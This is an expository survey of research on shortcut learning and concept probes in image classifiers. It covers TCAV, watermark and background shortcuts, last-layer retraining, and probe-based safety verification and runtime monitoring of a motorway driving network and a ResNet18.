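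In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) added transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures. Classifiers' performance fell by 10.6 per cent on average, according to *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023). Li and colleagues warn in their subtitle that shortcuts come in multiples and that mitigating one amplifies others.

Bykov and colleagues looked for other classes with the same problem. They added random seven-character strings, in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in digits, to 998 ImageNet pictures. For each class, they measured how well its score alone separated the pictures with added text from the originals. They did this for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, several ResNets and two vision transformers.

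Chinese characters affected the class scores much more than the other kinds of text. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has much to do with writing. In GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues call InceptionV1, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. The classes that responded most to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. Adding the watermark changed the class scores, so these networks used the text to classify images as well as representing it.

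Text is a task-related concept for cartons in the same sense as the octagon is for stop signs. ImageNet's makers presumably wanted a class of cardboard boxes, but the network is trained only on pictures and labels. To work out which concepts a network is likely to learn, we therefore need to know the names of its classes and what else the training pictures in each class have in common.

In *Cause and Effect* (2021), Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili showed that the concept a network learns depends on its training data. They trained two networks to classify the same ImageNet photographs of cats and dogs, with white captions added. For one network, the caption always named the animal. For the other, it was a random word. They then trained a copy of each network's later layers to detect the caption "dog", and measured whether the network answered "dog" only when this detector had found the caption.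 The score was 98 per cent for the network trained with correct captions. For the network trained with random words, they found no appreciable relationship between the caption and the answer.

A classifier can learn a shortcut that appears in only a minority of a class's pictures. In PASCAL VOC 2007, another collection of photographs, 15 to 20 per cent of the horse pictures have a watermark, and classifiers use it to recognise horses. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) recreated this by adding watermarks to 10 per cent of the horse pictures in a collection of horses and zebras. The network learned to use the watermarks, and in one example changing only the watermark changed its answer from "horse" to "zebra".

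Such shortcuts can survive when a network is adapted to a new task. Bykov and colleagues froze a DenseNet-161 and trained a new last layer to classify pictures from a different dataset, Caltech-256. The new class scores were also sensitive to Chinese characters. Removing the 0.5 per cent of units that responded most to the characters greatly reduced that sensitivity, and removing up to 10 per cent had no significant effect on accuracy.

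### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the right concept, or it may represent that concept but give it too little weight. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities using Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures that place birds from one set of photographs on backgrounds from another. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land.

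A classifier can score well on average by using the background. Researchers therefore divide the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and report the classifier's accuracy on its worst group.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which had already learned ImageNet, on several versions of the collection. They then tested it on the usual composites and on birds against plain grey:

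| Training pictures | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background did very badly on such pictures. When the background was removed, it did almost as well as the network trained only on birds, so it could recognise the birds but gave more weight to the background.

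Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a picture were roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the picture as "landbird". On a plain grey background, the score is 2 and the network correctly classifies the bird as "waterbird".

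Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps every layer except the last, which it replaces with a new linear probe for the label. The probe is trained on a small set of pictures in which the four groups are equally large, so the background no longer helps predict the label. This raised accuracy for the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly more than the 91.4 per cent of group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent because the background was a useful clue in that data.

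The method also worked on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1 per cent of the training pictures show blond men, and the networks tended to use gender as a shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy for the worst group from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared what networks learn in their earlier layers under different training methods. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 68.8 per cent with ordinary training and 90.6 per cent with group DRO. Retraining the last layer changed these to 91.1 and 90.0 per cent. So group DRO had mostly improved how the network weighted its concepts, and had not made the concepts easier to decode from the earlier layers.

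But Izmailov and colleagues also found that most of this result did not depend on training the whole network on Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, and trained only a new last layer. Its accuracy for the worst group was 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. For a larger network trained on more ImageNet classes, this extra training raised accuracy from 94.0 to 94.3 per cent. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive. The experiment therefore shows that a network can underweight a concept it already has, but it is poor evidence that the Waterbirds labels taught the network about birds. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of how well networks learn features. On CelebA, training on the new task improved the results for every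 network they tried, so those networks do seem to have learned something from it.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a better test of learning, a dataset called Dominoes in which each picture has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. They trained a small ResNet on these pictures without pretraining it on ImageNet. In the training data, the bottom half always matched the label, and the top half matched the label 95, 99 or 100 per cent of the time.

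When the halves always matched, the network relied entirely on the digit and misclassified every picture in the worst group. A probe on the last convolutional layer could still identify the bottom half well when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the wrong label in 1 per cent of the training pictures, the probe did almost as well on all three kinds of bottom half as a network trained on the bottom half alone. We would expect this from the gradient example, since a few exceptions can have a large effect on a neglected property.

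These results can be reconciled with Hermann and Lampinen's, because a property can become less readable during training and still be readable enough for a new last layer to use. Hermann and Lampinen compared each network with its untrained version and found that training can make a useful property harder to read. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly measured how well such a property could be read after training. The hard property in the lists of zeros and ones was a more extreme case, because the network often failed to compute it at all.

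Classifiers also rely on the background more than its predictivity justifies. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99 per cent of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy for birds on the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose again when they made the bird larger, or removed patches of the background or its colour.

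Retraining the last layer doesn't always remove a shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues often saw little improvement on chest X-rays, where the shortcut for a collapsed lung was the tube used to treat it. They suggest that the original network may already have weighted its features correctly.

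The method also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to have pictures that break the link.

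## When a probe's label misleads

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled pictures, so it can also learn a shortcut. If it does, it will still score well on new pictures collected in the same way, and its concept vector will still be named after the intended concept.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

A popular method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", tries to measure whether a network uses a concept as well as representing it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For each picture, it computes

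S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the list of a layer's activations and v is the concept vector. The rest of the network turns the activations into a class score h(a), and ∇h(a) lists how fast that score rises with each activation. S is therefore the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept.

The octagon probe described earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5). If the slopes of the stop-sign score are (1, 0.5, 0), S is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so moving towards "octagonal" raises the score. In the earlier example where the network ignored the concept vector, the score depended only on a₁ + 2a₂, so the slopes were (1, 2, 0) and S was 2 − 2 = 0.

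The TCAV score for a class is the share of its pictures for which S is positive. If S is 1.5, 0.2, 0.01 and −0.4 for four stop signs, the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the positive values were a thousand times smaller, so a high score does not mean the concept has a large effect. Random directions also produce TCAV scores, so researchers train more vectors on random groups of pictures and check whether the concept's scores differ significantly from those of the random vectors.

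### Layers that disagree

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues tested TCAV on Elements, a set of artificial pictures. Each picture contains several objects whose colour, shape, texture, size and position the researchers control. To recognise a class such as "striped triangles" accurately, a network has to use both stripes and triangles, so the researchers know roughly what result TCAV should give.

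Probes for the same concept sometimes give opposite results in neighbouring layers. In one network, probes for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer. Yet when Nicolson and colleagues tested how crosses affected the score for "solid red squares", the vector from one layer suggested that crosses raised the score, while the vector from the next layer suggested that they lowered it.

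They also tested stripes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the probes were over 96 per cent accurate in every layer tested. The vector from a late layer suggested that stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while vectors from earlier layers suggested that the classes were not sensitive to stripes. (Leopards have spots, so the late vector may stand for patterned fur in general.)

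Concept vectors from different layers can disagree because they rarely represent exactly the same change. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, a − 1), where the earlier activation a is 0 for one picture and 3 for another. Adding 1 to a leaves the unit's output unchanged for the first picture but raises it by 1 for the second, so no single vector added in the later layer can reproduce the effect on both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that an exact match requires the calculation between the two layers to be linear, except for a component that repeats at intervals of exactly the concept vector. They consider this unlikely in a real network. When they searched for the later vector that best matched an earlier one for stripes, some error always remained, although the ordinary concept vectors matched better than random ones.

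Nicolson and colleagues scored each pair of concept and class to find out how often the disagreement affects TCAV. The scores run from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when all the layers give the same direction of effect. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 23 per cent of the Elements pairs and 14 per cent of the ImageNet pairs scored 0.5 or lower, and for those pairs at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction to the rest. They recommend testing several layers.

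### Vectors that carry other concepts

The same researchers trained networks on three versions of Elements to see how concepts become mixed. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always appeared together. The concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept. The octagon and the word STOP present the same difficulty.

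Concepts that exclude each other often had vectors pointing in partly opposite directions. An object in Elements has only one colour, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

In the version where only triangles could be red, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the class depends only on stripes and shape. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". They argue that the network probably doesn't use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles. But a network that treated red as an extra sign of a triangle could also recognise them all. It would make its mistakes on red striped squares, which the training data did not contain.

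A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a probe on pictures with stripes only on the left, they got a vector for "stripes on the left". In a convolutional layer, the vector has one weight for each channel at each position, so researchers can calculate the length of its part at each position. If the weights are (3, 4) at one position and (0, 0) at another, the lengths are 5 and 0, and the second position doesn't affect the probe's output.

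They used such vectors to study a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left of the picture. The vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. This dependence on position was informative because the class itself depended on position. It would mislead someone who meant to test for stripes anywhere in the picture.

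### A skin-cancer classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 12 medical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three possible shortcuts: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

Probes trained to separate a medical concept from random pictures were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the random pictures were replaced with ones labelled as lacking the concept. But the vectors for two opposites, "regular blood vessels" and "irregular blood vessels", then became each other's closest match. Their cosine similarity was 0.11, while the similarity between "regular blood vessels" and every other concept was zero or negative.

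The researchers suspect this happened because both probes used the same negative examples. Suppose the average activations are (1, 1) for regular vessels, (1, −1) for irregular ones and (−1, 0) for pictures without either. The directions from the last group to the other two are (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both mostly represent whether vessels are visible. The direction from irregular to regular vessels is (0, 2), which represents only regularity. A concept vector's meaning therefore depends partly on the negative examples, although people usually name it after the positive ones.

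The TCAV scores showed few signs of a problem. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular medical features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful scores, so a plausible result is not enough to validate a probe.

The probes for possible shortcuts were 80 to 90 per cent accurate, but the results were inconclusive. The ruler appeared to make a prediction of malignancy more likely at one layer and less likely at a later one, although the probes' accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point. The vector for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the picture. Flipping some of the training pictures made the probe more accurate but barely changed this dependence.

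They suggest comparing layers, checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected, and mapping where each vector has its largest weights. These checks can expose a bad vector, but passing them doesn't prove that its label is right.

### One name for several groups

A single vector can also hide differences among pictures that share a label. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* trains a separate vector for each picture to distinguish the positions that show a concept from the rest of the picture, then examines how these vectors are distributed. A network may, for example, represent near and distant cars separately, and its representations of buses and trucks may overlap. The study reports that such splits and overlaps are common in the six kinds of network it examined.

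Suppose that near cars produce the activations (4, 0), distant cars (0, 4), trucks (2, 2) and empty road (0, 0). The sum a₁ + a₂ separates cars from the road, but it is 4 for trucks too. No linear probe can separate all the cars from the trucks, because trucks lie exactly halfway between the two groups of cars. Any flat boundary with both groups on one side also has the trucks on that side. Separate probes for near and distant cars would solve the problem, but a researcher with a single label for cars might conclude that the network confuses cars with trucks.

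Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent may split what should be one concept into unconnected pieces and mix it with others. They call this a fractured, entangled representation. They compared small networks that generate the same single picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others trained by gradient descent. In such a network, one can display everything a hidden unit does as an image. The outputs looked the same, but the evolved networks were much more orderly inside.

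This comparison is a reason not to infer well-organised concepts from good performance, but it is weak evidence about classifiers. A network that draws one picture never has to recognise the same part in another, whereas a sign classifier has to recognise octagons in thousands of photographs. The curve circuits in InceptionV1 show that gradient descent can produce orderly structure in a classifier. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations may also limit large networks, but their comparison does not test this.

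### Probes and backgrounds

A probe that marks an object's position can still depend on the background, because the area around a position also affects the activations there. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested this by cutting out objects and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. They used seven networks and two sets of concepts, one with 50 kinds of object and the other with 20.

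The table shows how much the probes' average IoU for some of these objects changed on four kinds of background, as a percentage of their IoU on arbitrary backgrounds. These probes average the vectors for individual pictures:

| Object | Road | Field | Indoors | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | −2.4 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −15.8 |
| Wild boar | +0.1 | +4.6 | −8.3 | −11.1 |
| African elephant | −2.8 | +5.4 | −11.7 | −17.2 |
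| Street sign | −5.3 | +3.7 | −8.8 | −11.3 |
| Boathouse | −13.2 | +24.2 | −36.0 | −38.9 |

The paper's figures hardly support its main example, that probes detect wild animals less well on roads, which would matter for a self-driving car. On roads, detection drops slightly for foxes and elephants and does not drop for wild boar. A second type of probe, trained on all the pictures together, gives similar results, with changes of −0.9 per cent for foxes and +0.7 per cent for wild boar. The drops are much larger indoors and against machinery.

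A probe may also score lower on some backgrounds for reasons other than treating the usual background as evidence for the object. Machinery has many edges and textures, which may make any object harder to outline. Some of the road scenes used to test street signs may contain real signs that nobody labelled, and a probe would lose points for correctly marking them. The researchers tried to filter out such scenes but acknowledge that the filter makes mistakes.

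Retraining the probes gives better evidence of where the weakness comes from. When Schwalbe and colleagues also pasted the training objects onto random backgrounds, the probes did better on new backgrounds and as well or nearly as well on the original pictures. So some of the weakness must have come from the pictures used to train the probes, and one new background per object was enough to reduce it. Any weakness that remains after retraining may come from the network itself. The study did not test whether the network made more mistakes on the backgrounds where the probes did badly.

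### Human names for a network's features

Better pictures can correct a probe that detects the wrong thing, but some philosophers doubt that the network has the concept at all. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticises the common argument that networks must have learned certain human concepts because they can now do a task that people use those concepts to do. This doesn't follow if the task can be done in other ways. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by laces and pleats, by a texture that people never notice or by the background of the photographs.

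Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. As evidence for the human concepts, he cites TCAV results, such as a classifier that associates aprons with women. He also points out that networks trained for one task are useful for others, so they can't be relying only on accidents of one dataset. But noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, so it must also respond to something that people ignore.

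Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. That part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. A probe tests only something like the first condition. Freiesleben found the existing evidence for single units unconvincing on both conditions, partly because removing one unit usually had a small effect. The later experiment on ski resorts partly addresses this objection, since removing 20 units together nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. The result supports the idea that small groups of units matter, but not that a single unit represents a concept.

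Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that concepts are hard to name from example pictures, which show some of the things a concept applies to but do not settle what it means. Where we see an aeroplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the same part of the photograph. If a method chooses names from a fixed list, even the best name on the list may be wrong.

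A unit's name also lets us predict how it will respond to new pictures. If a unit detects aeroplanes, it should respond to a dull wooden one and ignore a shiny pipe with bars. The drawings of curves used to test InceptionV1 checked a prediction of this kind, because they showed curves without the clocks that had accompanied them in photographs. We can also test a name by intervening on the network. If we remove the supposed aeroplane detector, the network should get worse at recognising airfields and hangars but not, say, kitchens.

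No finite number of tests can rule out every other description, so Räz's objection still holds in principle. In practice, a description that matches "octagon" on every picture a car could encounter would work just as well in a safety check. The dangerous alternatives are those that match on all the test pictures but differ on a faded or half-covered sign. Räz accepts that networks learn relations between concepts that go beyond their labels. He recommends combining methods for finding concepts that have different weaknesses, and testing them on artificial data with labelled parts.

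### Features that nobody would list

The pictures used to test a name can only help if someone has thought of the right alternatives. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study a kind of feature that is easy to overlook: a unit that becomes more active when a concept is absent. Such a unit needs a negative weight from a detector of that concept and something else to activate it. For example, it might compute

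max(0, red − bar).

A unit that responds to red signs unless they have a horizontal bar could help separate stop signs from no-entry signs. A person asked what identifies a stop sign would probably mention the octagon, the red and the lettering, but not the absence of a bar.

To look for such units in ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found the patches of photographs that lowered each unit's activation most. They then took the 100 pictures that activated the unit most strongly and pasted one of these patches, or a random patch, into a corner. The table shows the average activations:

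| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Chosen to lower the activation | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The chosen patches lowered the activation more than random ones did in all three networks, most clearly in the two convolutional ones, so the damage that any pasted patch does to a picture can't explain the result. In several examples, a unit responded to features of one dog breed, and features of a similar breed suppressed it. One such pair was the border collie and the Leonberger. The researchers chose these examples by looking at pictures, so the examples don't show how many units work this way.

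Hesse and colleagues also showed that a network can use an absence as a shortcut. They added a coloured patch to every harmless skin lesion in the training data and to none of the malignant ones. An existing method penalises the network for using the patch to support the correct answer, "benign". This leaves it free to treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer, so they added a penalty for any effect of the patch on the "malignant" score. The table gives average accuracy over the two classes:

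| Training | No patches in the test | Patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for both scores | 81% | 59% |

A network trained without any patches also reached 81 per cent on pictures without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. The other test suggests some bias remained, because the network with both penalties recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 per cent of those with one. A search for units that respond to patches could miss part of this problem, because the relevant unit may be most active when there is no patch.

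Where a feature is active can also be misleading. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 directions in the vision transformer DINOv2, then examined which of them a linear probe relies on to classify ImageNet pictures. For many classes, the most important directions included an "Elsewhere" feature, which was active across much of the picture but not on the object itself.

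Someone who looked only at where this feature was active might call it "grass" or "background". But when Fel and colleagues removed the object from the picture, the feature disappeared even though the surroundings remained. They suggest the feature means roughly "the object is somewhere in the picture, but not here". They also allow a simpler explanation, that the transformer has copied evidence about the object to other positions. Removing the object shows that the feature depends on it, but does not distinguish between these explanations.

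DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures, and only the probe was trained on class names. The labels therefore caused the probe to use "Elsewhere" features but can't have caused the network to form them. Fel and colleagues also question whether directions are the right way to describe the network's concepts. Their working hypothesis is that activations combine a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. A concept would then be a region around such an example, and moving too far along a "rabbit" vector could leave that region instead of making the picture more rabbit-like.

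## A motorway driving network: proofs that rest on a learned concept

If a probe detects something other than what it is labelled as detecting, a safety argument that relies on it may fail. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) relies on a probe to verify a driving network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and returns the next waypoint and the direction the car should face. It is a backup for a conventional system that finds objects and lane markings and then works out where to drive.

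The network outputs driving values instead of class scores, but a bend in the road is a concept relevant to its task, as an octagon is to recognising stop signs. The verification method would also work on class scores.

One requirement might be that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. A few inequalities are enough to define "far to the left" because the outputs are numbers. But nobody can write a formula that picks out all the images in which the road bends to the right from the pixels alone. Even with such a formula, a verification program would have to work through every layer of the network, starting from what may be millions of pixels.

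### Replacing a phrase with a classifier

Cheng and colleagues replace the phrase "the road bends to the right" with a small classifier. They train it on the activations of a layer near the output, using images that people have labelled. It is a probe in the sense used so far, except that it can be a neural network with layers of its own. The verification program then searches for a list of activations that the classifier labels as a right bend and that makes the remaining layers steer far to the left.

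If no such list exists, no image can make the network steer far left while the classifier reports a right bend. This is the layer-abstraction lemma. It holds because every image produces some list of activations at the chosen layer, and the program has ruled out all the dangerous ones. The program can therefore ignore the earlier layers, which make up most of the network. Finding a dangerous list doesn't prove that a dangerous image exists, because there may be no image that produces that list.

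A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the layer has two activations, and the rest of the network computes a steering angle of

10(a₁ − a₂) degrees,

where positive angles are to the right. The classifier reports a right bend if a₁ is at least 1, and "far left" means −15 degrees or less. The list (1, 5) gives −40 degrees, so the proof fails. But perhaps no photograph of a road ever produces an activation of 5.

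One remedy is to calculate how large the activations can get if every pixel may take any value in its range. These limits hold for all images, so a proof that uses them is valid. However, they also allow images without texture and others that no car would encounter, and Cheng and colleagues found that experts rejected the resulting counterexamples as too unrealistic.

They therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation. If both activations in the example stayed between 0 and 2, the furthest left the network can steer on a reported right bend is 10(1 − 2) = −10 degrees. This proves that the network never steers far left within that region, but not that it never steers straight ahead, since (1.5, 1.5) gives an angle of zero.

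Separate limits for each activation can still be too loose. If the training images produced only the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the limits would also allow (0, 2). Cheng and colleagues sometimes also had to record the range of the difference between neighbouring activations. In the example above, the difference is always zero, which excludes (0, 2).

### An alarm for unfamiliar activations

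A new image can produce activations outside the region seen in training, where the proof doesn't apply. The car must therefore check the activations for every image while it drives and raise an alarm if they leave the region. Cheng and colleagues recommend such an alarm even without a proof, because unusual activations may reveal a gap in the training data or a situation the system wasn't designed for.

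An earlier experiment with traffic signs gives some idea of how often an alarm like this would go off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, trained a classifier on the German benchmark and monitored a quarter of the 84 units in its last hidden layer. They recorded which of these units were active for each correctly classified training picture of a stop sign. A new picture raised an alarm if its pattern differed from every recorded pattern in more than a chosen number of units:

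| Units allowed to differ | Pictures that raised an alarm | Share of alarms where the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With the loosest setting, more than half of the alarms pointed to a real mistake, although the classifier was wrong on only 3.27 per cent of pictures. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 240 pictures, which would mean 11 alarms and 6 mistakes in the last row, so the result is encouraging but could easily have come out differently with other pictures.

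In the motorway proof too, a smaller region makes it easier to prove that the network is safe, but more ordinary images will fall outside it and set off the alarm.

### When the classifier misses a bend

The proof covers images that the classifier labels as showing a right bend, which may not include every image that shows one. Cheng and colleagues first assume that the classifier labels every possible image correctly. They then allow for mistakes. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ.

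Here are invented figures for 10,000 images:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a right bend | 1,900 | 200 |
| Classifier reports none | 100 | 7,800 |

The classifier misses 100 bends, so γ is 0.01 and the guarantee holds for 99 per cent of images. The 200 false reports don't weaken the guarantee, because they only make the proof cover more images than it needs to, but they can make the proof harder to find. If some of the 200 images show left bends, the network may be right to steer left, and the program will count this as a violation.

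The guarantee also requires the network to behave safely on any right bends that the classifier missed in its own training images. Researchers can check this by running those images through the network.

A guarantee of 99 per cent may sound stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not of right bends. In the table, the classifier misses 100 of 2,000 right bends, or 5 per cent. On a straighter road with only 200 right bends in 10,000 images, it could miss half of them and γ would still be 0.01. A classifier that never reported a right bend would make the proof trivial, yet on this straighter road the formula would still give a guarantee of 98 per cent. Anyone relying on such a proof therefore also needs to know what share of right bends the classifier misses.

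The misses may also coincide with the network's own mistakes, since the classifier and the steering depend on the same activations. Suppose glare makes a right bend produce the activations of a left bend. The network will probably steer left, and the classifier will probably miss the right bend. The proof then doesn't apply, and the alarm doesn't go off because the activations look like those of any other left bend. So even if γ is small, the misses could include many of the cases that matter most. Cheng and colleagues give no value of γ for the Audi network and don't test whether the two kinds of mistake occur together.

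### What the proof covered

The images came from one stretch of the A9, a German motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues used the region seen in training to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided that the classifier is correct and the alarm does not go off.

They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend. They suspect the network is at fault, but the region may also contain activations that no road produces, as in the example with two activations. Some motorway bends are also so gentle that steering almost straight may be correct.

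For other conditions, they could not build a working classifier. When they trained one to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes from activations near the output, it did about as well as chance. Such vehicles matter to a driver, but the late layers of this network seem to carry little or no information about them.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with the information-bottleneck theory, according to which a network that turns a large input into a small output gradually discards whatever the output doesn't require. A waypoint in the car's own lane usually depends on the road and not on the traffic beside the car, so the network would discard information about that traffic. Neural collapse similarly reduces differences within a class.

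This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers did not measure how much information each layer contained or report whether a classifier on an earlier layer could detect the vehicles. Success on an earlier layer would support the idea that later layers discard the information, but failure may mean that the network never represented vehicles in a readable form or that the classifier needed more training images. Hermann and Lampinen's results are another reason for some caution, because the properties their networks didn't need usually became harder to read but could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

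Whatever the cause, a missing concept prevents this kind of proof. An earlier layer might still contain the concept, but starting there would give the verification program more layers to analyse. The later layers, which are easiest to verify, are therefore most likely to have lost concepts unrelated to the output.

It may still be possible to show that the network is unsafe. If the late activations are the same whether or not there is a vehicle in the next lane, the waypoint is also the same. A network that ever moves into that lane would then also do so when the lane is occupied. Cheng and colleagues expect that collecting more images or altering existing ones could produce such a counterexample.

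### Taking concepts from captions

The motorway method needs a labelled set of images for every concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid this labelling in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, which represents images and captions as points in the same space. To get a direction for "metallic", they average CLIP's activations for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

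They tested the method on a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, including trucks, cars and frogs, with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Its activations mean nothing to CLIP at first, so the researchers learn a translation between the two networks:

z = Mw + d

Here w is the list of 512 activations in ResNet18's last hidden layer, and z should be close to the activations that CLIP produces for the same picture. Training chooses M and d to minimise the difference.

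The rules they verify compare two concepts. One such rule is that if the network answers "truck", then z must be closer in direction to "wheels" than to "ears". If q₁ and q₂ are the directions for the two concepts, this means

z · (q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖) > 0.

Since z is a weighted sum of the activations in w plus a constant, the whole comparison is a linear probe on ResNet18 whose weights come from captions instead of labelled pictures.

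As in the motorway study, the verification program only has to check the layers after w. This network has just one such layer, which computes the class scores as weighted sums, so the program only has to solve linear inequalities. It took at most a few seconds per rule. Mangal and colleagues used human annotations to derive 522 rules, such as "wheels" ranking above "wings" for trucks, and kept those that held for over 95 per cent of the training pictures.

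They also restricted the proof to activations between the lowest and highest values seen for a class. The program still found violations, and they report that the rules held only in small regions. Excluding misclassified pictures made the regions smaller and the violations less severe. Splitting each class into ten or eleven groups of pictures with similar activations helped further. But in three of these groups, the rules held only because the region had shrunk to a single list of activations, so the proof covers hardly more than a test on one picture.

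Some of the violations may come from activations that no real picture would produce. Mangal and colleagues often found this cause, and they point out that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic activations exactly. Their study had no alarm, unlike the motorway study, but they suggest checking the rules while the system runs.

This method also assumes that the translation preserves the meaning of ResNet18's activations. On new pictures, the translation accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's activations, so it may make mistakes. CLIP classified one photograph of a plane correctly when given the picture itself, but classified it as a ship, as ResNet18 had, when given the translated activations. Mangal and colleagues take this as evidence that the translation is imperfect, but ResNet18 may instead have represented the plane badly.

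### Finding the source of a mistake

The second explanation is the basis of a later method for debugging the same network. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) looked at the 163 test pictures that ResNet18 had misclassified. CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. For each of these, the researchers translated ResNet18's activations and gave them to CLIP. If CLIP now misclassified the picture, they attributed the mistake to the layers that had produced the activations. If CLIP still classified it correctly, they attributed the mistake to the last layer, which turns the activations into class scores. By this test, 61 mistakes came from the earlier layers and 84 from the last one.

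To test the method, they damaged the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights:

| Where the damage was | Mistakes blamed on earlier layers | Mistakes blamed on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers throughout | 4,271 | 405 |
| Last layer | 101 | 4,571 |
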